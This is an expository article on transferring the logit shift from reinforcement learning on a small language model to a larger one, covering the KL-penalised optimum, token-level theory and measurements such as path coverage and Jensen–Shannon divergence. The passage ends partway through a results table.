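# Transferring the effects of reinforcement learning from a small language model to a larger one

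## What RL changes in a language model, and the claim that the change does not depend on size

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a stage in the training of large language models. The model writes answers to a set of problems, a program or another model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. This is expensive, especially for larger models. Since 2025 several research groups have therefore tried running RL on a small model, measuring how its predictions changed, and adding that change to the predictions of a larger model that hasn't had the RL training. Whether this works depends on how similarly RL changes small and large models.

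### Next-token prediction

A language model reads a stretch of text and predicts what comes next. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For every token in the vocabulary the model computes a score, the logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

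p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u))

Here z(v) is the logit of token v, and the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be 67%, 24% and 9%. Logits of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same probabilities, because only the differences between logits matter. Adding 1 to a single logit multiplies the ratio of that token's probability to any other token's by about 2.7.

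To produce text, the system picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. It can pick the most probable token every time (greedy decoding) or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities (sampling). Every later prediction depends on the tokens already picked, so one different token early on can lead to a different solution.

A model learns most of its predictions during pretraining on a very large body of text. The base model is the model just before the RL stage under study. Often it has only been pretrained, but sometimes it has also had supervised fine-tuning, which is training on worked examples.

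### RL with verifiable rewards

*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open models, introduced the name "RL with verifiable rewards" for the kind of RL discussed here. A function checks whether the model's answer is correct, for instance by comparing it with the known solution to a math problem, and gives a fixed reward if it is and zero otherwise. This function replaces the reward model, a separate network that earlier RL from human feedback used to predict which answers people would prefer.

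*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) describes the training as a loop. The model generates a group of answers to each problem in a batch, the checker scores them, the optimiser updates the model, and the updated model generates the next batch. A popular version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The update makes the tokens of above-average answers more likely and those of below-average answers less likely. If the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, the differences are all zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

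That detail gives some reason for caution about the claim that the change does not depend on size. A small model will always fail on some problems that a large one occasionally solves, and it will struggle with others that the large one always gets right. The two can therefore learn from different problems in the same set.

### The RL shift and the combination rule

One can measure what RL did by running the same text through the model from before and after RL and subtracting the first set of logits from the second. The difference, called the RL shift, has one number for every token in the vocabulary at each position in the text. If a token's number is higher than another's, RL raised its probability relative to the other token. Subtracting log-probabilities instead of logits changes every number at a given position by the same constant, which does not affect the probabilities that softmax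 produces.

The small model before and after RL is the source pair, and the larger model that is to receive the shift is the target. The rule for combining them is:

combined logits = target logits + λ × (small RL model's logits − small base model's logits)

λ is the transfer strength. At λ = 0 the target is unchanged, and at λ = 1 it gets the whole shift. At each step the system runs all three models on the same text, combines their logits, applies softmax, picks a token and appends it to that text. No model's weights change. If the target were the small base model, λ = 1 would reproduce the small RL model exactly. The method assumes that something similar holds when the target is bigger.

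Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, wrote the same rule in terms of probabilities. The combined probability of a token is proportional to

p(target) × [p(small RL) / p(small base)]^λ

so the source pair supplies a multiplier for each token. Very unlikely tokens are a weak point, since the models' estimates there are unreliable. *DExperts* deals with this by discarding everything outside the target's own likely candidates before applying the multiplier.

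Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) point out in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* that the terms can also be regrouped when λ = 1. The sum is then the small RL model's logits plus the difference between the large and small base models' logits. Read this way, the rule gives a small trained model the benefit of more pretraining. Both readings describe the same arithmetic, which assumes that the effects of size and RL add up without interacting.

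Subtracting and adding logits token by token makes sense only if each logit stands for the same token in all three models, so the models must share a vocabulary, though they need not belong to the same family. Some methods avoid this requirement. In *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025) matched tokens across vocabularies by similarity of spelling, which let a small Qwen model guide larger Llama, OLMo and EXAONE models. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) combines predictions over single bytes, which lets a pair of 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models steer an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

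The rule is older than RL for reasoning and descends from Geoffrey Hinton's 2002 "product of experts". The 2021 work used it to control tone. One small model had learned from toxic comments and another from harmless ones, and the difference between them steered a larger model away from abuse. *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) applied the rule to chat models as emulated fine-tuning, and Liu and colleagues followed with proxy-tuning in 2024. *RAST* (Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues, May 2025) applied it to pairs of models before and after RL for mathematical reasoning. By July 2026 two groups had begun to use the shift as a training signal for the larger model, so that three models no longer have to run for every token.

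### The size-invariance hypothesis

Ouyang and colleagues also gave a reason to expect the transfer to work. They argue that RL teaches a model little that is new, and instead draws out habits the base model already has, such as trying another approach, going back after a mistake or checking a result. If so, RL needs to adjust the probabilities of only the few tokens that trigger those habits ("Wait", "check", "instead"), and not the great majority, which carry the mathematical content. These adjustments affect how the model reasons rather than what it knows, so they should depend little on its size. In the abstract, they state the hypothesis that the changes in output probabilities are "largely model-size invariant". In the introduction, they suggest more cautiously that the adjustments may not depend strongly on scale.

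The premise that RL changes few tokens has held up well, though the premise that it teaches little is still in dispute. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with two versions of it trained by different RL methods. The next-token distribution barely changed at more than 83% of positions under one method and more than 98% under the other. Supervised fine-tuning of the same model changed far more. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the few changes matter. They had a 4-billion-parameter base model write solutions to 120 problems from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, and substituted the RL model's token wherever the two models' top-ranked tokens differed. Substituting about 4% of tokens in this way raised accuracy from 10.0% to 18.4%, compared with 19.3% for the RL model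 itself.

A few tokens can still have a large effect. In the same experiment, the average solution grew from about 3,200 tokens to about 6,200, although the base model wrote 96% of it. If a transferred shift gets a few of these choices wrong, the errors may harm just as much of the solution.

The finding that RL changes few tokens is weak evidence that it makes the same changes at every size. Both of these experiments compare a model with an RL-trained version of itself. RL could change 4% of the tokens in two models of different sizes but change different tokens in each, or change the same tokens by different amounts. For example, writing "Wait" is most useful to a small model where it tends to make mistakes, and a large model may make mistakes elsewhere. The *RAST* paper does compare shifts across sizes directly, but it acknowledges that the theory behind the transfer is underexplored.

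### What a size-independent shift would save

Much of the time in RL training is spent generating answers. The model has to generate new ones after every update because the update changes the model, and a larger model generates each token more slowly. Gholipour and colleagues cite measurements in which generation takes roughly 70% to over 90% of the time of a training step. In their own measurements, which used shorter answers, it took 49% to 58%.

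The best public figures come from Olmo 3, a family of open models. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that the last training stages of the reasoning version, mostly RL, took about 10,000 GPU-hours at 7 billion parameters and about 97,000 at 32 billion. (A GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour.) That is nearly ten times the computing for less than five times the parameters, though two runs are too few to establish a scaling law. At the larger size, generating answers, which averaged over 10,000 tokens each, used 87% of the energy of those stages. These figures cover only the final runs. Trial runs and failed runs made up more than 90% of the project's RL computing, so a team that could do its experiments on a small model would save much more computing than one large run uses.

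However, this method requires extra computation for every answer. Adding the shift from a 14-billion-parameter pair to a 32-billion-parameter target means running 28 billion extra parameters for each token, which nearly doubles the computation. A smaller pair requires less computation, but the shift must then transfer across a larger difference in model size.

### Direction, amount and gain

"RL does the same thing at every size" can mean at least three things, and papers on the subject often run them together.

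- **Direction.** At each position the shift favours and suppresses the same tokens in the same proportions. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which treats each shift as an arrow with one coordinate per token and compares where the arrows point. It ignores their length.
- **Amount.** The shifts are equal number for number, give or take the constant that softmax ignores. Only then is λ = 1 the right setting everywhere.
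- **Gain.** RL adds the same number of points of accuracy to a small model as to a large one.

Direction can hold even when the other two do not. Suppose a solution has just gone wrong and the next token can only be "Wait" or "So". The model finds its mistake and gets the answer right only if it writes "Wait", so its accuracy equals the probability of "Wait".

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
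| Logits before RL ("Wait", "So") | 0, 2 | 1, 0 |
| RL shift ("Wait", "So") | +2, −2 | +0.5, −0.5 |
| Accuracy before RL | 12% | 73% |
| Accuracy after RL | 88% | 88% |
| Gain | 76 points | 15 points |

The two shifts point in the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 1, but the small model's shift is four times as large and its gain is five times as large. Equal shifts would not have produced equal gains either, because a model that is already likely to write "Wait" has less room to improve. If RL had moved the large model's logits by the same +2 and −2, its accuracy would have risen from 73% to 99%, a gain of 26 points.

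Adding the small model's full shift to the large model has that effect, and pushes the large model well past where its own RL would have stopped. The excess does no harm here because this setup makes more checking always better. In a real solution, a model that writes "Wait" at nearly every opportunity may never finish.

Ouyang and colleagues use the word "invariant" to cover all three senses. They compare shifts between sizes by cosine similarity, which tests direction. They set λ to 1 in their main experiments, which assumes the amount without testing it. They judge success by how much of the accuracy gap to a large RL-trained model the transfer closes, which concerns gain. For a 32-billion-parameter target, the transfer closes 85% of that gap on average with a 14-billion-parameter pair, but 63% with a 7-billion-parameter pair. Later papers tend to claim less. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy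 Distillation*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe only the direction as "largely disentangled from model scale" and treat the strength as a setting to choose. Too little strength gives a signal too weak to help, and too much distorts the predictions. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue that the right amount cannot be worked out from the source pair, because the size of the shift depends on how the small model's training was set up.

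If the amount is wrong by the same factor everywhere, it is easy to correct with a single value of λ. In the invented example, λ = 0.25 brings the large model to exactly 88%. If the factor were four at one token and one at the next, no single value would correct both.

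## What the theory of KL-penalised RL predicts

The main theoretical argument for size-invariance starts from the KL penalty, which many RL methods use to keep the trained model close to the starting model. With this penalty, the best possible result of training has an exact formula. The formula implies that RL shifts the probabilities of whole answers in the same way at every model size. It does not imply this for single tokens, which the combination rule works on.

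### The best possible result of training

Let π(y) be the probability that a model gives to a complete answer y to some problem, which is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. The reference model, π_ref, is usually the model before RL. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of π from π_ref is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over answers drawn from π. It is zero if the two models are identical and positive otherwise. KL-penalised RL looks for the model that maximises

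average reward − β × KL divergence from π_ref

where β sets the cost of moving away.

Both terms are averages over answers drawn from π, so they combine into one average, of r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), where r(y) is the reward. Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the objective is

−β × average of log( π(y) / [π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)] )

The expression in square brackets would be a probability distribution if it summed to 1 over all possible answers. Dividing it by its sum, Z, turns it into one, written π*. The objective then equals β log Z minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. Training cannot change the first part, and the second part vanishes only when π equals π*. The optimum is therefore

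π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a compact version of this proof, but the result is much older. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the result as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the likelihood, and the trained model as the posterior.

Taking logarithms gives

log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) = r(y)/β − log Z

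The left side is the RL shift for a whole answer. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used this identity to train models on human preferences without a separate reward model, since the log-ratio already contains the reward. The reward computed this way from a pair of models is called the implicit reward. It leaves log Z undetermined, but log Z is the same for every answer to a given problem, so it cancels when comparing two answers to that problem.

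### Whole answers

Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. RL then multiplies the probability of every correct answer by exp(1/β) relative to every wrong answer. At β = 0.25 the factor is about 55. Nothing about the base model enters into it. Two models of different sizes that reach the optimum with the same reward and the same β therefore have the same shift, apart from the constant log Z. Here is what that means for a problem that a small model solves 20% of the time and a large one 80%:

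| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before RL | 20% | 80% |
| Shift of each correct answer | +1.54 | +0.22 |
| Shift of each wrong answer | −2.46 | −3.78 |
| Difference between the two shifts | 4 | 4 |
| Accuracy after RL | 93% | 99.5% |

The amount is the same at both sizes, although accuracy rises by 73 points for one model and by less than 20 for the other.

Transfer of whole answers should then be exact. Multiplying the large base model's probability for each answer by the small pair's ratio π*/π_ref and rescaling gives a distribution proportional to π_large(y) exp(r(y)/β), which is what RL on the large model would have produced. Setting the transfer strength to λ changes the factor to exp(λr(y)/β), which gives the optimum for a penalty of β/λ, so doubling the strength is equivalent to halving the penalty.

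Mitchell and colleagues' emulated fine-tuning and Feng and colleagues' training method are both based on this argument. Mitchell and colleagues also point out that it applies to any fine-tuned model, however it was trained, because every such model is the exact optimum for some reward, namely its log-ratio to the reference. This makes the method widely applicable, but it also means that the identity always holds, so it gives no evidence that transfer works. We need separate evidence that the implicit reward matches the one the checker gave and doesn't also contain habits peculiar to the small model.

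*LaSeR* (2025) contains a small test of this. It tracks the log-ratio between Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, an RL-trained model, and its base model over 32 of the trained model's solutions to one AIME problem. If the implicit reward were the checker's reward, the log-ratio summed over a solution could take only two values, one for right solutions and one for wrong. Instead, the running total rose with the number of tokens in all 32 solutions, and longer solutions tended to end with higher totals. Wrong solutions are usually longer than right ones, so the implicit reward was a poor guide to which solutions were correct.

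On text that the trained model writes itself, the expected log-ratio at each token is a KL divergence, which is never negative, so even small changes of style add up over thousands of tokens. Results from one model on one problem are weak evidence about RL in general, but they show that at least one real run ended far from what the formula predicts.

### Single tokens

A decoding system can't reweight whole answers directly, because Z is a sum over every answer the model could write. It has to choose one token at a time, so it needs the optimal distribution for each next token.

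Take a partial answer s and a possible next token v. The optimum's probability for v is the total probability of all answers that begin with s and then v, divided by the total for all answers that begin with s. Each total is the reference model's probability of getting that far, multiplied by the average of exp(r/β) over the ways the reference model would finish, and divided by Z. Z cancels, and the shift of token v is

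log E[exp(r/β) | s, v] − log E[exp(r/β) | s]

where E is the average over the reference model's own continuations. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, give this as a known theorem for any process in which an action fully determines the next state. Text generation qualifies, since adding a token to a given text always produces the same longer text. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, prove the equivalent statement for the running total of a model's token log-ratios.

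With a reward of 0 or 1, the average of exp(r/β) is 1 + p × (exp(1/β) − 1), where p is the chance that the reference model gets the right answer from that point. The shift in a token's probability therefore depends on how likely the model is to reach the right answer after writing it, which can differ between a small model and a larger one.

The shifts of all the tokens in an answer add up to r/β − log Z again, because the intermediate terms cancel. Models of different sizes must therefore have the same total, up to the constant, but they can spread it over different tokens. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) derives the general rule that a token's log-ratio, multiplied by β, is its immediate reward plus the change in the value of the position, meaning the reward still to be expected after allowing for the KL penalty. When the reward comes only at the end, every earlier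 shift reflects a change in that value. For example, a large model's expected reward might fall sharply at a subtle error in the last step, while a small model had already gone wrong in the second line.

Suppose two models can write either "check" or "so" at some point in a solution, and β is again 0.25. The table gives invented success rates for two such choices.

| | Success after "check" | Success after "so" | Shift of "check" relative to "so" | Factor by which the odds of "check" change |
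|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier problem, small model | 30% | 10% | 0.99 | 2.7 |
| Easier problem, large model | 90% | 80% | 0.12 | 1.1 |
| Harder problem, small model | 1% | 1% | 0 | 1.0 |
| Harder problem, large model | 50% | 20% | 0.86 | 2.4 |

On the easier problem, checking is necessary for the small model but mostly unnecessary for the large one. If the large model was equally likely to write either word, its own RL would raise the probability of "check" from 50% to 53%, while the transferred shift would raise it to 73%. A transfer strength of 0.12 would lower the transferred result to 53%.

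On the harder problem, the small model almost always fails whatever it writes, so RL doesn't shift it towards either word. The large model would benefit a good deal from checking, but the source pair has no shift to transfer, and changing the transfer strength only multiplies zero. The shifts that would help the two models can also have opposite signs. A large model that is nearly always right might do worse by checking, for instance because it runs out of room to finish, and then the transferred shift would push it in the wrong direction.

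The condition for agreement is easier to see when the penalty is weak. As β falls, the relative shift of two tokens approaches the logarithm of the ratio of their success rates, which doesn't depend on β, and the optimum approaches the base model restricted to correct answers. Two models will then have about the same shift if choosing one token over the other multiplies both models' chances of success by the same factor. At β = 0.25, for example, a small model with success rates of 30% and 10% has a shift of 0.99, and a large model with rates of 60% and 20% has a shift of 1.04. But if the large model already succeeds 50% of the time after "so", no other token can triple its chances. Agreement should therefore break down on problems that are easy for the large model, as well as on those that are hopeless for the small one. The theory gives most reason to expect transfer on problems in between.

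A small model can still hold the right signal for a large one. Zhou and colleagues used a 1-billion-parameter model to guide a 70-billion-parameter one, and they trained the guide on the large model's own results. In their method, the large model writes part of an answer with guidance and finishes it without guidance, and the guide learns to predict the reward. The guide thus estimates how often the large model will succeed, which is what the formula requires. However, the large model has to generate all those answers, and transfer is meant to avoid that computation.

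The token-level error is compatible with exact transfer for whole answers because the combination rule rescales the probabilities to sum to 1 at every token, whereas the exact method would rescale once, over all answers. Mitchell and colleagues describe their per-token rule as an approximation for this reason. If the target is the small base model, the source pair's multipliers already average to 1 at each token, so the rescaling changes nothing. For a larger target they don't, and the rescaling removes the difference. This loses information about which partial answers lead to better-rewarded finishes for the large model. The token-level training rule of Feng and colleagues has a similar limitation, because it credits each token with its own shift and ignores later shifts.

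### Where the source pair's ratio means little

The formulas also assume that the source pair's probabilities are meaningful for every token the large model might plausibly produce. Suppose the small base model gives some token a probability of one in a million and the small RL model gives it one in ten thousand. Both figures are unreliable, but their ratio is 100. If the large model gives the token 5%, and the other tokens keep their relative probabilities, its combined probability is 84%.

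The ratio of two distributions is usable only where both give some probability, a requirement that Xie, Zhang and Gong (2026) call a support condition in *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment*. Softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so for language models the condition is a matter of degree. It applies to the text so far as well as to the next token. Once the large model has written a step that the small one never would, both source models are predicting the continuation of unfamiliar text, and their difference may be mostly noise. The *DExperts* filter would let the token in the example through, because the target model gives it a fairly high probability. Zhang and colleagues, whose small Qwen model guided larger models from other families, also name mismatched output distributions as a limit on the method. To address this, they trained the small model further on pairs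 of right and wrong answers, one from each model.

In September 2026, Xie and colleagues studied image and video generators. These models start from random noise and remove it over a few dozen steps. At each step, the model predicts a velocity, which is the direction and speed in which to move the picture. The method adds the difference between the small aligned model's velocity and the small base model's to the large model's velocity, rather than adding a difference in logits. Xie and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to multiplying the large model's distribution at that noise level by the small pair's probability ratio. They also prove that, up to a constant, the ratio equals the average of exp(r/β) over the ways the *small* model would finish the picture. This is the image counterpart of the token formula, and it has the same weakness when a different model finishes the picture.

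In practice, transferring the shift from a pair of 2.5-billion-parameter Stable Diffusion models, trained to follow instructions about objects and their arrangement, raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on GenEval, a test of that skill, from 0.68 to 0.90. The small RL-trained model scored 0.93. On placing objects correctly relative to each other, the large model improved from 0.28 to 0.91. There was no RL-trained version of the large model for comparison, so these results show that the shift was useful at the larger size, but not that the large model's own RL would have produced the same shift.

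Xie and colleagues write that leaving the shared support explains a transfer boundary they measured, but the only boundary they report is a limit on how strongly the shift can be applied. Every source pair they tried helped. As they raised the strength, five of six scores rose and then fell, while the sixth, for legible text in images, levelled off. They attribute the fall to over-optimisation, because at high strength, training for human preference made pictures gaudy and training for correct arrangement made them lose their backgrounds. That is consistent with leaving the shared support, but it would also happen if the shift were valid everywhere and simply too large. Separating the two explanations would require a source pair that fails at every strength.

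The condition is not sufficient. In the example with "check" and "so", both models may give both words plenty of probability, yet the right shifts still differ by a factor of eight. The problem may be smaller for images, since a half-finished picture probably constrains the result in much the same way whichever model completes it, whereas the chance of successfully completing a half-written proof depends heavily on the model.

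### How real training departs from the formula

The claim about whole answers also depends on both runs maximising the same objective. GRPO makes the objective depend on the model, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, worked out the optimum for this case, leaving out the limit that GRPO puts on the size of each update. After one round, the shift of a correct answer exceeds that of a wrong one by about

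1 / (β √(p(1 − p)))

where p is the model's success rate on the problem before the round. Under the plain objective it would be 1/β for everyone. On a problem that the small model solves 10% of the time and the large one 50%, the difference is 3.3/β for the small model and 2/β for the large one. On a problem where the rates are 50% and 90% it is the other way round. So with GRPO even the whole-answer shift depends on size, by a factor that changes from problem to problem, and no single transfer strength can correct it. Later rounds repeat the calculation with the new success rate, and Mroueh proves that accuracy settles at a level above where it started.

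Some runs have no KL penalty (β = 0). Any model that always answers correctly is then optimal, so the starting point and the course of training determine which correct answers it gives. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a simplified model of RL, training without a penalty collapses onto whichever valid strategies the base model already used most. The source pair would then transfer the small model's most-used method to a large model that may have a better one.

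Actual runs stop long before such a collapse, and stopping early may matter more than the penalty. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that explicit KL penalties often made little difference compared with stopping once the divergence reached a set level. An unpenalised run that ends early may therefore resemble a penalised one with some unknown β. The video experiments of Xie and colleagues also suggest this. Their source pairs relied on early stopping with no KL penalty, yet the shift from a 1.3-billion-parameter pair raised a 14-billion-parameter model's preference score from 0.229 to 0.284, about as much as the small model's own gain. They accordingly treat the shift in this case as a direction and make no claim about its size.

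A published β is not always informative either. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (October 2026), the runs with correct rewards use β = 0 and those with random rewards use β = 0.01. The penalty term in the code compares the model with its reference, but its gradient does not depend on the reference model's probabilities, so a different reference would give the same update. The paper therefore does not treat β as a pull towards the reference.

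One also cannot recover β from the models themselves, because the shift contains only the ratio r/β. A reward of 1 with β = 0.25 produces the same shift as a reward of 4 with β = 1. Feng and colleagues therefore hold that the source pair does not reveal the right transfer strength, and they adjust the penalty on the large model as its training proceeds. Even knowing β would not determine the transfer strength for single tokens, because the exact exchange between λ and β holds only for whole answers. With β = 0.5, the small model in the easier example would have a shift of 0.58. Doubling that shift gives 1.15, whereas training with β = 0.25 would have produced 0.99.

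### How a shift spreads from one problem to others

The formula for the optimum treats each problem separately, as if training on one had no effect on the rest. The October 2026 theory by Cheng and colleagues deals with models that are trained on some problems and then tested on others. By "transfer" they mean transfer between problems within one model, and they prove nothing about model sizes, but their results bear on how useful a source pair is for a problem outside its training set.

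Their simplified model first picks a strategy from a fixed list and then writes an answer using it. Each choice is sampled from a softmax over scores that are linear in fixed features of the problem, and training changes only the weights. They assume that the features of the training problems are orthogonal (linear independence would be enough), that some setting of the weights can separate right answers from wrong ones, and that the KL penalty is positive but shrinks towards zero.

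Under these assumptions, training provably converges to an optimum of the exponential form derived above, at both stages. On a new problem, each strategy's shift is, up to a constant, a weighted sum of its shifts on the training problems. The weights measure how similar the new problem's features are to those of each training problem. As the penalty shrinks, only the strategies with the most support from similar training problems remain, and the model uses them in the same relative proportions as the base model did. If none of these strategies works on the new problem, the model's success rate there falls to zero. In this theoretical model, supervised fine-tuning preserves only strategies that appear in the demonstrations, while RL strengthens every strategy that works on the training problems.

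The weights matter for size-invariance because they come from the model's own features. A small and a large model will generalise a shift in the same way only if the same problems are similar under both models' features, and the theory doesn't guarantee this. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 math problems, and the two models' scores moved in opposite directions on many tasks outside mathematics. These models are similar in size but come from different families, so the result shows that the starting model matters but provides little evidence about the effect of scale.

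Another theorem concerns coverage, measured by pass@N, the share of problems for which at least one of N sampled answers is correct. It adds the assumption that an answer is right exactly when its strategy is valid. For N = 1,024, one can put it as follows:

- RL lowers pass@1,024 by more than 10 points if it eliminates every valid strategy on at least 20% of problems, and the base model's success rate was above 0.3% on at least 95% of them.
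- RL raises it by more than 5 points if the base model's success rate was at most 0.024% on at least 20% of problems, and RL brings the rate above 0.3% on at least 95%.

Coverage can therefore rise or fall even though the list of strategies never changes. Both happened to the Qwen model after training on mathematics. Its pass@1,024 rose from 34% to 51% on BoxNet, a task where the base model rarely succeeded, but fell on the 2024 AIME even as its single-attempt accuracy improved. On a sample of 240 questions, the average number of distinct strategies it used per question fell from 3.24 before RL to 2.66 after. About 13% of its answers used a strategy that did not appear in any of the base model's 16 attempts at the same question, but 16 attempts are too few to tell whether such a strategy was new or just rare. The danger for a larger target is that the source pair suppresses a strategy that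 the small model seldom needed on its training problems but the large model could have used.

The same theory also predicts what happens when training stops early. For a single training problem, and once the model's skill at carrying out strategies has stopped improving, Cheng and colleagues derive how fast the probability p of choosing a valid strategy grows. Their equation implies that when the penalty is small, the log-odds of a valid choice rise at a rate proportional to p(1 − p). If a large model starts at 50% and an otherwise identical small one at 1%, the large model's log-odds initially shift about 25 times as fast. Both models would reach the same shift with enough training, but if both runs stop after the same number of steps, the small model's shift will be furthest from complete on the problems that were hardest for it at the start. The equation also assumes exact averages over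 all possible answers, whereas a real run samples only a handful. A group with no correct answer gives GRPO no learning signal, so on the hardest problems the small model's shift may never start to grow.

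## Token-by-token comparisons of models before and after RL

Under the theory, two models of different sizes can have the same total shift over an answer but spread it over different tokens, so where the shift from RL falls has to be measured.

### The path coverage rate

Teacher forcing lets researchers compare models' predictions token by token. The researcher feeds each model the same fixed text one token at a time and records what it predicts at each point. The next token always comes from the text, whatever the model predicted, so every model sees the same context throughout. If two models each wrote their own solution to a problem instead, the solutions would soon differ, and later predictions would not be comparable because they would follow different texts.

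Ouyang and colleagues used teacher forcing to measure what they call the path coverage rate. An RL-trained model generates a solution by greedy decoding, and the base model predicts each token of that solution from the text before it. The rate is the share of tokens in the solution that the base model also ranks first. On 50 solutions to problems from MATH500, a set of 500 math problems, the average was 96.03% at 7 billion parameters, 95.60% at 14 billion and 95.22% at 32 billion. The paper describes the set-up only for the 32-billion pair, Qwen2.5-32B and a version of it from SimpleRL-Zoo, a public collection of RL-trained models. Presumably each smaller base model was tested on solutions from its own RL-trained version.

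A rate of 95.22% means that the base model would have chosen a different token 4.8% of the time. The RL-trained model's answers on MATH500 average 659 tokens, so the two models differ at about 31 tokens per answer, or one in every 21. Any of these differences can change the rest of the solution. If the base model were generating on its own, its answer would probably diverge from the RL-trained model's within a sentence or two. Teacher forcing replaces the base model's choice with the RL-trained model's token after every mismatch, so a rate of 95% doesn't mean that the base model would have written 95% of the solution on its own.

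Ouyang and colleagues also ran the test on the 32-billion-parameter base model with a transferred shift added. The match rate rose from 95.22% to 96.37%, which removes only about a quarter of the mismatches, yet their method closes up to 85% of the accuracy gap. Either most of the mismatches have little effect on accuracy, or the steered model reaches correct answers through steps that the RL-trained model would not have taken.

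The original rates all compare a model with its own base, so they show only that RL changes few tokens. If RL picked 4% or 5% of tokens independently at each of two sizes, about one token in 500 would change at both, yet the two rates would look just as similar. A study of transfer would need to measure how many of the large model's changed tokens the small pair also changes, and whether it makes the same replacements. The *RAST* paper doesn't give that figure.

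### Where the changed tokens lie

The path coverage rate counts only changes of first rank. *Sparse but Critical* (March 2026) uses the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence instead, which measures how far apart two whole distributions are. One averages the two distributions, computes the KL divergence of each from the average, and takes the mean of the two results. The value is 0 for identical distributions and can't exceed log 2, about 0.69. The study treats values above 0.1 as high. Here is how the two measures differ when the next token can only be "so" or "check":

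| Probability of "so" before RL | Probability of "so" after RL | Does the first choice change? | JS divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 45% | Yes | 0.005 |
| 55% | 95% | No | 0.119 |

The path coverage rate would count the small change but not the large one. In practice, too, about 30% of the RL-trained model's first choices at high-divergence positions were already the base model's first choice.

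The Qwen team had two RL-trained versions of Qwen2.5-32B write 32 solutions to each problem of the 2024 AIME, and compared each version with the base model on that version's solutions. One version was trained with SimpleRL, which keeps the model relatively close to its starting point. The other was trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that drops the KL penalty and lets unlikely tokens gain more probability in each update. SimpleRL left more than 98% of positions nearly unchanged, and DAPO left more than 83%. But DAPO was much more accurate, at 45% compared with 26% for SimpleRL. The main *RAST* experiments took their source pairs from the SimpleRL family, so the very high path coverage rates may be more typical of mild RL than of RL in general.

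The base model's uncertainty largely predicts which predictions RL changes. Uncertainty is usually measured by entropy, which is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens share it. Most positions that RL left unchanged had low entropy. SimpleRL mainly changed predictions that the base model was unsure of, whereas DAPO also changed some confident ones. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.95 between a token's entropy and the change in its log-probability, measured on continuations of math problems. The most-changed 5% of tokens accounted for half of the total change.

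Part of that correlation, though, comes from how logits convert to probabilities. Suppose RL raises one token's logit by 1 relative to all the others. If the token had a probability of 50%, its log-probability rises by 0.38, but if it had 99%, the rise is only 0.006. The same logit shift at every position would therefore also produce a strong correlation with entropy. The finding shows where RL changes behaviour, but the logit shift may be less sparse than those changes. This matters for transfer because the combination rule adds logits. A shift that barely changes the small model's probabilities at a low-entropy position could change the target's substantially if the target has high entropy there.

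RL mostly reorders tokens that the base model already ranked highly. At high-divergence positions, over 90% of SimpleRL's top-ranked tokens and over 80% of DAPO's were among the base model's top three. Only about 5% of DAPO's top-ranked tokens had a base probability below 1%, and almost none of SimpleRL's did. This is encouraging for transfer, since a larger model will probably have most of the same tokens among its candidates.

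Which words change is less clear. Ouyang and colleagues listed words for branching out, backtracking and checking, and found that both RL and transfer made the 32-billion-parameter model use them more often. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) similarly reports that RL on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model shifted logical words such as "But" and "So", while supervised fine-tuning also shifted many words irrelevant to the task. In *Sparse but Critical*, the high-divergence tokens include reasoning words but also common function words and pieces of equations. "The" is one of the most frequent of these tokens, yet its divergence is low at most of its occurrences, so the effect of RL on a word can depend on where it appears in a solution.

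### Swapping tokens between the two models

The Qwen team substituted tokens much as *What RL Brings to Reasoning* did, but in both directions, putting RL tokens into the base model's text and base tokens into the RL model's. They swapped a token wherever the divergence between the two models exceeded a threshold. They could also cap the number of swaps, and once the cap was reached, the model writing the solution finished it alone. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-32B, leaving out swaps where both models had picked the same token.

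| Test | RL method | Tokens swapped in | Changed tokens per answer | Accuracy without swaps | Accuracy with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
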